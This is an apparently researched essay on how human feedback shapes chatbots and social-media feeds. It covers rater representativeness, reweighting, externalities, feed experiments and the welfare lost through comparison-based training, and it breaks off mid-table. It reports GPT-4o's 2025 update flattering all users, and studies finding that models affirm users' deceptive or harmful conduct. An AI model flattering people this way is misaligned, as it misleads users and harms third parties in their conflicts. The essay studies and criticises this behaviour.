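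To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday prompts and picked their favourite of four answers to each. The researchers had chosen three of the answers to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range of the models' scores covered only 41% of the human scores.

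Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers separately, as is usual in RLHF, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average and one that favoured survival values 30% of the time. When they asked a model to write all four answers together and make them represent diverse values, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

The researchers also tested whether a model could learn these values from PRISM's prompts. A judge based on GPT-4o simulated a rater who always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as tradition. Training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, barely changed how the model answered. Training on the deliberately varied answers produced models that beat the original model on the chosen value about 70% to 90% of the time. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the test shows what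 a model can learn from the candidate answers, but not how real people would rate them.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators.

| | InstructGPT | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | 1,500 participants | 3,603 annotators |
| Where they come from | Mostly the US and Asia | 75 countries of birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
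| Share in English | At least 96% | 99% | 34% |
| Raters per prompt | Usually one | One | At least ten on 2,582 prompts |
| Candidate answers | Sampled from OpenAI's own models | Sampled separately from up to four models | Mostly written together to be diverse |

The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, close to the average of about 65, so the comparisons do not seem to be concentrated among a few people the way Facebook reactions are. The prompts with ten or more annotators are also valuable because they show which answers divide people. But the dataset covers only five countries, and the answers a model generates to be diverse may still leave out values that matter to some raters.

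### Feedback from ordinary users

Large companies employ full-time annotators, but they also collect feedback from ordinary users, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind the flattering GPT-4o update. In principle, this makes the pool much larger. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that users in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback as of January 2024, but that the company discloses little about how it collects feedback. The number of countries doesn't show how many people in each one give feedback, or who they are.

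ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Users are good judges of answers to their own questions, but some click carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones. The company shows answers from two different models, A and B, where A is known to be stronger. The chance that a user picks A's answer is then

P(A) = ½ + η · (μ − ½)

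where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick A, and η measures the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always pays attention. If μ is 0.7, attentive users pick A 70% of the time and random clickers 50%. The company can estimate η from each user's history and keep only the attentive users' choices.

The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A careful user whose unusual tastes lead them to prefer B's answers half the time would look exactly like someone clicking at random. A filter meant to improve data quality would therefore discard their choices. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into clusters if μ varies, but unless the clusters capture the relevant differences in taste, the filter still removes people with minority tastes from the data.

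### Reweighting and how it can fail

If a developer knows how raters differ from users, it can give some raters more weight. Suppose that 60% of users belong to group X and 40% to group Y. In group X, 80% prefer answer A to answer B, and in group Y, 30% do. Support for A among all users is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

But only 20% of the raters belong to group X, and 80% to group Y. If the raters in each group are typical of it, measured support is

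0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

The raters favour B although the users favour A. To correct this, the developer divides each group's share of users by its share of raters. Each rater in X gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each rater in Y a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Weighted support is then

0.2 × 3 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

In RLHF, the developer would multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight. With the same reference model and κ = 10 as in the earlier 60–40 example, the trained chatbot then gives answer A 98% of the time instead of 2%.

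Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise, because it then depends heavily on the few raters in X. In this example, 1,000 reweighted raters are about as informative as 550 recruited in the right proportions. If no member of X rates at all, reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the raters in each group have the same preferences as the rest of the group. Suppose that only half of the X members who answer prefer A, although 80% of the whole group does. The weighted estimate is now

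0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

True support is still 60%, but even after reweighting the developer concludes that most users prefer B. The group shares are right, so the usual check, comparing raters' demographics with users', would not reveal the error.

For this to happen, X members who prefer B must be four times as likely to answer as those who prefer A. Zhao and colleagues surveyed political Reddit communities and found a twofold difference between people who believed they were in the majority and people who did not. A twofold difference within X would give an estimate of 52%, well below 60% but still correctly above one half. Adding characteristics such as age or religion helps only if they account for the link between people's opinions and whether they answer.

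### What can a developer conclude without assumptions?

Suppose that 10% of users answer, and 60% of those prefer A. These supporters make up 6% of all users. Without an assumption about the other 90%, the developer knows only that support for A among all users lies between 6%, if every silent user prefers B, and 96%, if every silent user prefers A.

More generally, if a share s of users answers and a share p of them prefers A, then

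s · p ≤ true support ≤ s · p + (1 − s)

The width of the range is 1 − s, the share of users who stay silent. Having ten times as many users would not change the width if the response rate stayed the same. Proving that a majority prefers A requires s · p to exceed one half, so more than half of all users have to answer. About 1% of the people reached by Donati and Song's campaign left a comment, so a range based on comments alone would be about 99 percentage points wide.

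The extremes are unlikely, and mild assumptions narrow the range. If support among silent users is within 20 points of support among those who answered, it lies between 40% and 80%, and overall support lies between 42% and 78%, so the majority could still prefer either answer.

It is usually better to ask some of the silent users directly. Suppose the developer picks 200 of them at random, gets them all to answer, perhaps by paying them, and finds that 45% prefer A. The estimate for all users is then 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 47%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points. These 200 answers are more useful than answers from thousands of extra volunteers, but only if nearly everyone in the sample responds.

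Platforms could at least show how many people stayed silent. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a paper by Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, describes how most users read political content without posting any, which misleads other users and researchers about public opinion. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, reports that one of their proposals is to display view counts as well as share counts.

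### Simulating the people who are absent

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit aggregation step to RLHF, which they call reinforcement learning from collective human feedback. In the simplest version, a jury ranks the candidate answers to each prompt. The developer then combines the rankings using a voting rule it has openly chosen, and trains the reward model on the result. This requires several raters per prompt, which Community Alignment has for some prompts and PRISM lacks.

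A more ambitious version predicts the judgements of people who gave none. The developer trains a model ψ to predict how a person with characteristics f would rate answer y to prompt x. It then draws up a list of N sets of characteristics that represents everyone the system affects, and computes the reward as

r(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y))

where W is a rule for combining ratings, such as the average. The developer could also hold a simulated election among candidate answers and train the chatbot to imitate the winner, or hold one each time a user asks a question.

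An ordinary reward model is trained on ratings from whatever mixture of people happens to supply them. This approach has the advantage that the developer has to state whom the simulated electorate represents and which rule combines their ratings, so others can criticise both choices. The model can also predict the missing ratings of people who rated only some answers, much as collaborative filtering does.

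But simulation does not remove the assumption behind reweighting. Suppose that f records only whether someone belongs to group X or Y, and that W takes the average. If half of the X members who answered prefer A, ψ learns that X is evenly split, and the simulated electorate gives A 42%, the same wrong figure as before. Simulating a million voters would give the same result and make it look more precise than it is. Conitzer and colleagues recognise a similar limit, since they expect the predictions to hold only for people, prompts and answers that resemble the training data. People who were not asked, or who chose not to answer, are the most likely to differ from those data.

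Characteristics also leave much of a person's taste unexplained. Kirk and colleagues found that participants who asked essentially the same question still disagreed about the answers, and Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within every country. Replacing individuals with typical members of their group can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose a group contains 40% of users, and 90% of the group pref
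er A, compared with 40% of everyone else. True support for A is 60%, but if every simulated person votes for their group's more popular answer, A gets only 40%. The developer can avoid this error by having ψ predict the distribution of opinion within each group, but needs enough data from each group to learn it.

Simulating people also raises an ethical objection, because a simulated person cannot refuse to take part, complain that the options are bad, or raise a consideration nobody had thought of. PRISM's designers had participants describe their values in their own words, partly to avoid reducing people to demographic categories. Whether a prediction can ever replace someone's consent depends on who ought to have a say.

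Simulated raters therefore seem most useful for getting more out of a good sample. A developer who wants to use them to predict the answers of people outside the sample should first survey some of those people, chosen at random, and compare their answers with the predictions.

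## How does one person's feedback affect people who gave none?

People who never click, rate or reply still get feeds and answers shaped by other people's feedback. Economists call this kind of effect an externality, a harm or benefit to others that is left out when an action's success is measured. For example, a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but the factory's accounts don't include that harm. Here the action is giving feedback, and the measure of success is whatever the system is trained to increase, such as engagement or reward.

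### Adding up the effects of a reply

Let a stand for one piece of feedback from person i, such as a reply to a post. Its effect on everybody else is

E(a) = Σ [u(j, with a) − u(j, without a)], summing over everyone except i

where u(j, ·) is person j's utility. Harm to person i is not part of this sum. Someone whose angry replies fill their own feed with infuriating posts has a real problem, but they bear that cost themselves.

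Suppose a reply is worth +1 to the person who writes it. The ranking system treats it as a sign of interest, so 100 other users each become five percentage points more likely to see the post. Seeing it costs each of them 0.3, compared with whatever they would have seen in its place. The total effect is

1 − 100 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5

The group is worse off, but the reply counts as a success under the engagement objective. The loss grows if some of the new viewers reply too. Each reply shows the post to five more people on average. If each of them has a 10% chance of replying, they add half a reply on average, which brings in more viewers, and so on. The expected number of replies is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2, so recorded engagement doubles and the loss also doubles, to −1.

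If the harm per view had been below 0.2, the first reply would have been worth having. External effects can also be positive, as when a reply corrects a false claim for other readers.

### Three routes

The first way is through shared model parameters. When a developer trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, the training changes the parameters that produce everyone's answers. Suppose the ratings raise the reward of agreeable answers by 0.2 relative to frank ones, and the reference model gives both equally often. With κ = 5, the share of agreeable answers rises from 50% to 73%, even for users who have never rated anything. Low-rank recommenders work similarly, since one group's ratings help determine which patterns of taste the system keeps.

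The second route is exposure. A like or reply can push a post into other people's feeds, even if the ranking model stays the same. Authors may then write more posts of that kind, which reach people who follow them for other reasons.

Third, feedback can affect people who don't use the system. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) mentions driving directions that cause congestion in otherwise calm neighbourhoods, and product recommendations that harm the environment. Suppose a navigation app finds from its drivers' recorded speeds that a side street is faster than the main road. If 600 drivers a day each save one minute, the app counts 600 minutes gained. If each of the 50 households on the street would give up 15 minutes a day to have it quiet again, the residents lose the equivalent of 750 minutes. The residents have no way to give the app feedback, and better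 sampling of drivers would not help them.

### Does some people's feedback change what others see?

A direct test of the externality would change one group's feedback and measure another group's welfare. The best-known feed experiments instead change or compare the feeds people receive, which shows how a ranking affects its readers but not whose clicks produced it.

*Influencing recommendation algorithms to reduce the spread of unreliable news* describes a field experiment on Reddit, where users vote posts up and down. The experiment encouraged readers of a world news community to fact-check articles from often-inaccurate sources. The community received about 494 comments a day on such articles, and the encouragement could cause about 27 more a day to include a link. The articles lost votes and fell in the rankings compared with a control group, far enough to drop out of view for most readers,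 although the community and the researcher had worried that the extra comments would make Reddit promote them. A change in some readers' behaviour therefore altered what everyone else saw, probably for the better, though the experiment did not measure whether the other readers were better informed.

### Whom do engagement-based feeds harm?

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

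The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility between political camps, by 0.24. They made readers angrier (0.27) and worsened their opinion of the other side (0.17). Users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (0.18).

This is evidence of harm to readers, at least from political tweets. It does not show how much of the harm comes from other people's clicks, because the ranking also uses the reader's own. The researchers measured reactions right after each tweet, so the effects may not last.

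Milli and colleagues' second analysis is more informative about third parties. They re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by whether the user wanted to see tweets like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but the hostility it removed was mostly towards the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking readers what they want therefore protected them more than it protected the opponents under attack. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility sharply without showing readers more tweets from their own side. However, the pool of tweets was small and engagement ranking had selected about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

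William Brady and colleagues went further by building the feeds themselves. Their 2026 study in *Nature*, which Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes, recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 American election, each participant used one of three feeds at random:

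- an engagement-based feed, modelled on those of X and Meta
- a chronological feed, which put the newest posts first
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the reach of the most prolific posters, made toxic posts less likely and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, so we can attribute these differences to the feeds.

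Readers were harmed here because their picture of other people became less accurate. This could happen to readers who engaged with nothing, but the experiment did not vary how much anyone engaged, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from a reader's own clicks and how much from other people's. The third feed is the most relevant to externalities because it limits the influence of the small group who post most. This group produces a disproportionate share of toxic posts, as it does of most other activity. Users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did. However, Bluesky's users lean left, and the feed changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from limiting prolific posters.

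*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, is about harm to the person who engages. It used feeds collected in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, unlike the posts the algorithm amplified, and people's replies explain part of the difference. According to 404 Media, replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm seemed to give replies extra influence. The pattern was stronger among Democrats.

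These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not change anyone's replies or feed. A shortage of posts that match Democrats' values could produce a similar pattern. If the feedback loop is real, people who reply in anger mainly harm their own feeds. The study does not measure how their replies affect others.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found large changes in what people saw but no clear harm to anyone. In an experiment in the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and assigned the feed at random. The 4,965 people who finished fell into two groups by the feed they had used before.

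Those who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became somewhat more conservative on current issues. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty, their feelings towards the two parties and their well-being did not change significantly. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political attitudes.

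Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which they keep following after they turn it off. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. But people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

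Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. This fits the idea that other people's engagement determines what a user sees. Some of the gap is probably due to the chronological feed showing newer posts, which have had less time to collect likes.

A change of opinion is not in itself a harm or a benefit, but it could affect other people through votes and public debate. The experiment did not measure those effects. In comments for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra argues that journalists and politicians bring what they see on X into newspapers and parliaments, where it reaches people who never use the platform. This is plausible, but the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán points out that the study provides no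 information about people who do not use social media.

### Do readers pass the effects on?

If people who see more hostility write more hostile posts, the harm from one hostile reply spreads beyond its first readers. The best evidence that they do comes from an experiment that one of its researchers describes in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments from a random part of the group for six weeks. These users' own posts became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they had written.

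The Bluesky experiment found no significant change in how participants posted, liked or shared. The two results are compatible if the Bluesky feeds changed exposure too little, or if the toxicity of people's writing changes more easily than how often they post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* suggests a mechanism. In four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how normal it was to post moral and emotional political content. This misperception was linked to stronger intentions to post such content, but intentions on a simulated platform are weaker evidence than real posts.

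The extension experiment also casts some doubt on whether feeds adapt quickly to each person's behavior. The extension hid toxic posts, so users could not engage with them, yet over six weeks the platforms kept serving as many as before.

Other researchers think the harm from algorithms is easy to exaggerate. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content, or that social media is a primary cause of polarisation. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, switching users to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. A later reply, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objects that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election,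 which reduced misinformation in the feed used for comparison. The X results are another reason for caution, because they suggest that turning an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done. None of these experiments could detect an effect that reaches everybody, because it would reach the control group too.

### How ratings made GPT-4o flatter everyone

The first route is simpler in chatbots because all users share one trained model. After its April 2025 update, GPT-4o flattered users whether or not they had ever rated an answer.

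OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Suppose that the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while predicted thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. The total reward with weight w on the thumbs is

frank: 1.0 + 0.4w

flattering: 0.8 + 0.9w

The frank answer wins when w is below 0.4. Just above that value, flattery has a small lead, which strong optimisation can turn into a large change in behaviour. The raters may not have wanted this result, since each judged only single answers.

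OpenAI's trial with a small number of users was poorly suited to reveal harm to other people because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, all of which come from the person in the conversation. Expert testers and evaluation datasets could in principle have caught the flattery, but OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for it. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

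OpenAI says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and likely amplified the shift, but it has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case shows that a change in training can affect all users within days, and the ratings were probably part of the cause.

### Flattery and the other person in the quarrel

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about conflicts with partners, friends and colleagues. The other person in the conflict never sees the answer and cannot rate it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or other harms. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, flattering answers made people less willing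 to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

A 2025 version by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes two experiments. It draws on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models' answers contradicted that judgment 51% of the time on average. In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read either a flattering answer or one that matched the forum's judgment. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the researchers randomly assigned each person a flattering or non-flattering version.

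| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (scale of 1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

The last row matters for training because users gave better ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. A developer who trains on these ratings would push the model towards flattery. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain part of the effect.

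Random assignment makes this good evidence that flattery changed people's intentions. It is less certain that flattery harmed anyone else. The researchers did not follow participants to see who apologised or question the other people in the conflicts. Some relationships do not deserve repair, and in the second experiment nobody knew who had been at fault. Both groups also used a chatbot, so the comparison does not show whether a flattering chatbot is worse than no chatbot.

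*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes another five studies, one of which repeatedly exposed participants to flattering advice and tracked their attitudes towards their close relationships. The paper reports that people came to find dealing with other humans harder and less rewarding. This change primarily harms the user, but friends and partners would presumably notice it too.

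The full externality requires four things: users must rate flattery highly, training on those ratings must make the model flatter everyone, the flattery must make people behave worse towards others, and those others must be harmed as a result. Experiments support the first, and OpenAI's account makes the second likely. For the third, there is good evidence about people's intentions but not about their behaviour. The fourth seems likely in many conflicts, but these experiments did not measure it.

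### Charging for the cost to others

The standard remedy for pollution is a tax equal to the damage, and a ranking formula can include something similar:

score(u, p) = Σ w(a) · P(a | u, p) − λ · H(p)

H(p) is the predicted harm that showing post p does to people other than the viewer, and λ sets how much this harm counts. In the reply example, the right penalty is 1.5, which lowers the reply's value to −0.5, so the system no longer has a reason to promote it. *Bridging Systems* (2023) describes how recommenders already predict several impacts of each possible placement, including harms such as a financial scam, and combine them into one score. A platform could add predicted impacts on third parties to that score.

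X's large penalty for reports does not protect third parties, because it applies only when a post annoys someone who sees it. A post that mocks a minority may delight its whole audience and incur no penalty. Feeds that follow users' stated values have the same limitation. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values their feeds should favour, and the resulting rankings were uncorrelated with those of their engagement feeds. The new rankings may well be better for users, but they protect third parties only if users choose values that do so.

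Finding H(p) is the difficult part, because no log records the 0.3 that each unwilling viewer lost. One approach is to ask people for a price. In a survey experiment linked to the toxicity study, 4,120 participants saw posts of varying toxicity and were asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. Toxic posts made people 18% more likely to open the comments. But only some toxic posts lowered welfare, so a flat charge on toxicity would penalise some posts that do no harm. This method also measures harm only to readers, so a platform would need to survey other people to price the harm to them.

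*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) adds a harm term to the objective of a recommender whose users' interests change in response to what it shows them. The paper proves that alternating optimisation, a common method that improves one part of a problem while holding the rest fixed, can give results arbitrarily far from the best. A platform that penalises harm but treats users' current interests as fixed may therefore make poor recommendations.

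A platform can instead limit how much one person's feedback affects other users. It could use a person's replies to rank only that person's own feed, which would prevent most of the effect on what others see, but it would then lose the information that makes collaborative filtering useful. Reducing the reach of the most prolific posters, as in the Bluesky experiment, discards less information. Neither method helps people outside the system, such as the residents of the side street.

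The largest test of alternative rankings so far found small benefits and small drawbacks. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It assigned 9,386 participants to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 on X, so changing a platform's ranking doesn't always reduce engagement.

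Users' experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news reduced hostility most but also made the experience worse, while promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones reduced hostility about as much with no significant loss for users. The second option seems clearly better if these estimates hold up. But the experiment changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, and everyone they interacted with kept the usual ranking. The researchers expect larger benefits if a platform changed everybody's feed, because people who write posts would adapt and less hostile users would share less hostile posts. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment could not test it.

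Interventions can also backfire by producing new feedback. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what users engaged with, the recommender apparently learned from the change, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The paper infers this mechanism from patterns in exposure and engagement, so the mechanism is less certain than the effect itself. The paper recommends judging such campaigns by their long-term effects on the whole system.

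OpenAI announced that it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction with its chatbots and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. Measuring long-term satisfaction should detect flattery that users later regret, but not flattery that harms someone else while the user remains happy with it. A developer could address some of these cases by asking a second group of raters to judge advice about a conflict from the other person's position, and including their ratings in the reward.

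### Should wishes about other people's feeds count?

People often have opinions about what others should see. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues note that users express them when they flag a post as misinformation or vote it down. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), 20 young Americans put together a news feed for an imaginary person. They prioritised accuracy and diversity but left room for posts the person would find entertaining or relevant. They rated the result as more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement. The sample was small and included only people whose behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences. People may also choose worthier news for a stranger than they would read themselves.

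Many people would object that such wishes are paternalistic. If I want a post and you want me not to have it, giving your wish the same weight as mine seems to give you a say in my life. It also counts a person's preferences several times over if many busybodies support them. On this view, a system should count only what each person wants for themselves.

The economist Amartya Sen published a theorem in 1970 that makes the objection more precise. Suppose a platform can show a post to Ann, to Ben or to nobody. Ann disapproves of the post and would like nobody to see it, but she would rather read it herself than have it corrupt Ben. Ben likes the post, but would most enjoy making Ann read it.

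| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nobody sees it | Ann sees it | Ben sees it |
| Ben | Ann sees it | Ben sees it | Nobody sees it |

If each person controls their own feed, "nobody" must rank above "Ann", and "Ben" must rank above "nobody". But both people prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so unanimity puts "Ann" above "Ben". These three rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that if people may have any preferences, no rule can always respect both unanimous preferences and even this small amount of personal control. The conflict disappears if the platform ignores each person's preferences about the other's feed, in which case Ben sees the post and Ann does not.

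The theorem gives a good reason not to count every wish about other people's feeds, but it does not justify ignoring how those feeds affect others. Someone who wants a colleague's chatbot to stop encouraging the colleague's anger at them is defending their own interests, as is a resident who wants an app to stop sending traffic down their street. A useful test is whether the person would still object if the other user's feed had no effect on them. If they would, the wish is a form of disapproval, and there is a strong case for not counting it.

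Ignoring such wishes altogether would not leave users in control of their own feeds either, because under engagement ranking, strangers' replies already influence what a person sees. Most of those strangers never intended this. A platform that disregards deliberate flags but counts angry replies gives accidental influence more weight than considered judgement.

The hardest cases are wishes that mix the two motives. Someone who flags a false rumour about vaccines may fear an outbreak, or may dislike the people spreading the rumour. Platforms can handle many of these cases by treating a flag as a report of possible harm to be checked, not as a vote. A report that a post is a scam can pass such a check, but a complaint that a joke is in bad taste usually cannot.

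## How much user welfare is lost by learning from comparisons?

A comparison records which answer a person prefers, but very little about how much they prefer it. A model trained on comparisons can therefore serve a group poorly even if every affected person is a rater and nobody's answers affect anyone else.

Suppose that 20% of people favour an answer over its rival by 5 units and 80% oppose it by 0.5, where a unit is a difference in utility multiplied by β, the sharpness of people's comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answer's share of wins is

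0.2 × σ(5) + 0.8 × σ(−0.5) = 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 ≈ 0.50

The option would win the same share of comparisons if everybody were indifferent. But 20% of users gain 5 units from it and 80% lose 0.5 units, so the average gain is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 units per user.

The two cases look alike because the logistic curve flattens. A gap of 0.5 units moves a person's chance of choosing the answer 12 percentage points away from an even split. A gap ten times as large moves it 49 points, only about four times as far, so strong preferences get less weight than their size warrants. Halpern and colleagues note that this happens with any curve that is not a straight line, even with only two answers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the share stays at one half however many people answer.

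*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that neither RLHF nor direct preference optimisation can always find the best model for average utility. If either method always did, a developer could work backwards from that model's probabilities to the average utility of each answer, but anonymous comparisons do not contain that information.

### How large can the loss be?

Some loss is therefore unavoidable, but it may have a limit. Theorists measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility under a given rule. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average utility they could have had.

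The measure comes from research on elections. In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012) proved that a rule that sees everyone's full ranking of m options can lose a factor on the order of √m of welfare, even if it may choose at random. A chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of answers, so this bound is of no use to its developer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, obtain much smaller losses by assuming that people choose noisily, each according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own utilities. As in the Pell Grant example, the noise reveals something about intensity. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and the rule sees unlimited comparisons, one from each person. With many options, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

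D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This number does not grow with the number of options. Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of D² for the Borda count, which RLHF approximates.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for Borda (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
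| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as raters become more consistent, because their choices then reveal less about intensity.

The opening example is close to the worst case. Suppose β is 5, 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. Comparisons between any two answers split about evenly, so the rule can't identify the special answer, and with a hundred answers it will almost always pick a different one. The Pell Grant case has the same structure.

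### Bounding the curve by straight lines

The proof that some rules reach D needs only two straight lines. Take β = 5 again. If a person values one option d more than another, their chance of choosing the better option exceeds one half by σ(5d) − ½. For d between 0 and 1, this curve starts with a slope of 1.25 and then flattens. It therefore lies below the line 1.25d and above the line that joins its two ends, 0.493d. It follows that, for any person and any options x and y,

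(chance of choosing x over y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · u(x) − 0.493 · u(y)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over everybody. Writing U for average utility,

P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y)

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side is at least zero, so U(y) is at most D = 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times U(x). A Condorcet winner beats every other option, including the one with the highest average utility, so that option's average utility is at most D times the winner's.

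A Borda winner has a weaker guarantee, because it does well against the average option but may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to use the inequality twice, which squares the factor. They also show that for large β, Borda's distortion can reach about β, twice the best possible value. Their results leave open where Borda's distortion lies between β and the order of β².

The same bounds apply to leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models, and the site ranks the models by a Bradley–Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues infer that the top model could be about β times less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. They also prove that the loss can be unlimited when the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, and the site shows new and highly ranked models more often. These results describe what could happen, and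 the paper does not estimate the leaderboard's actual loss.

### When the model must stay near its reference

RLHF can do worse than the Borda count because training may move the model only a limited distance from the reference model. Suppose there are three answers, β is 5, and people have these utilities:

| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
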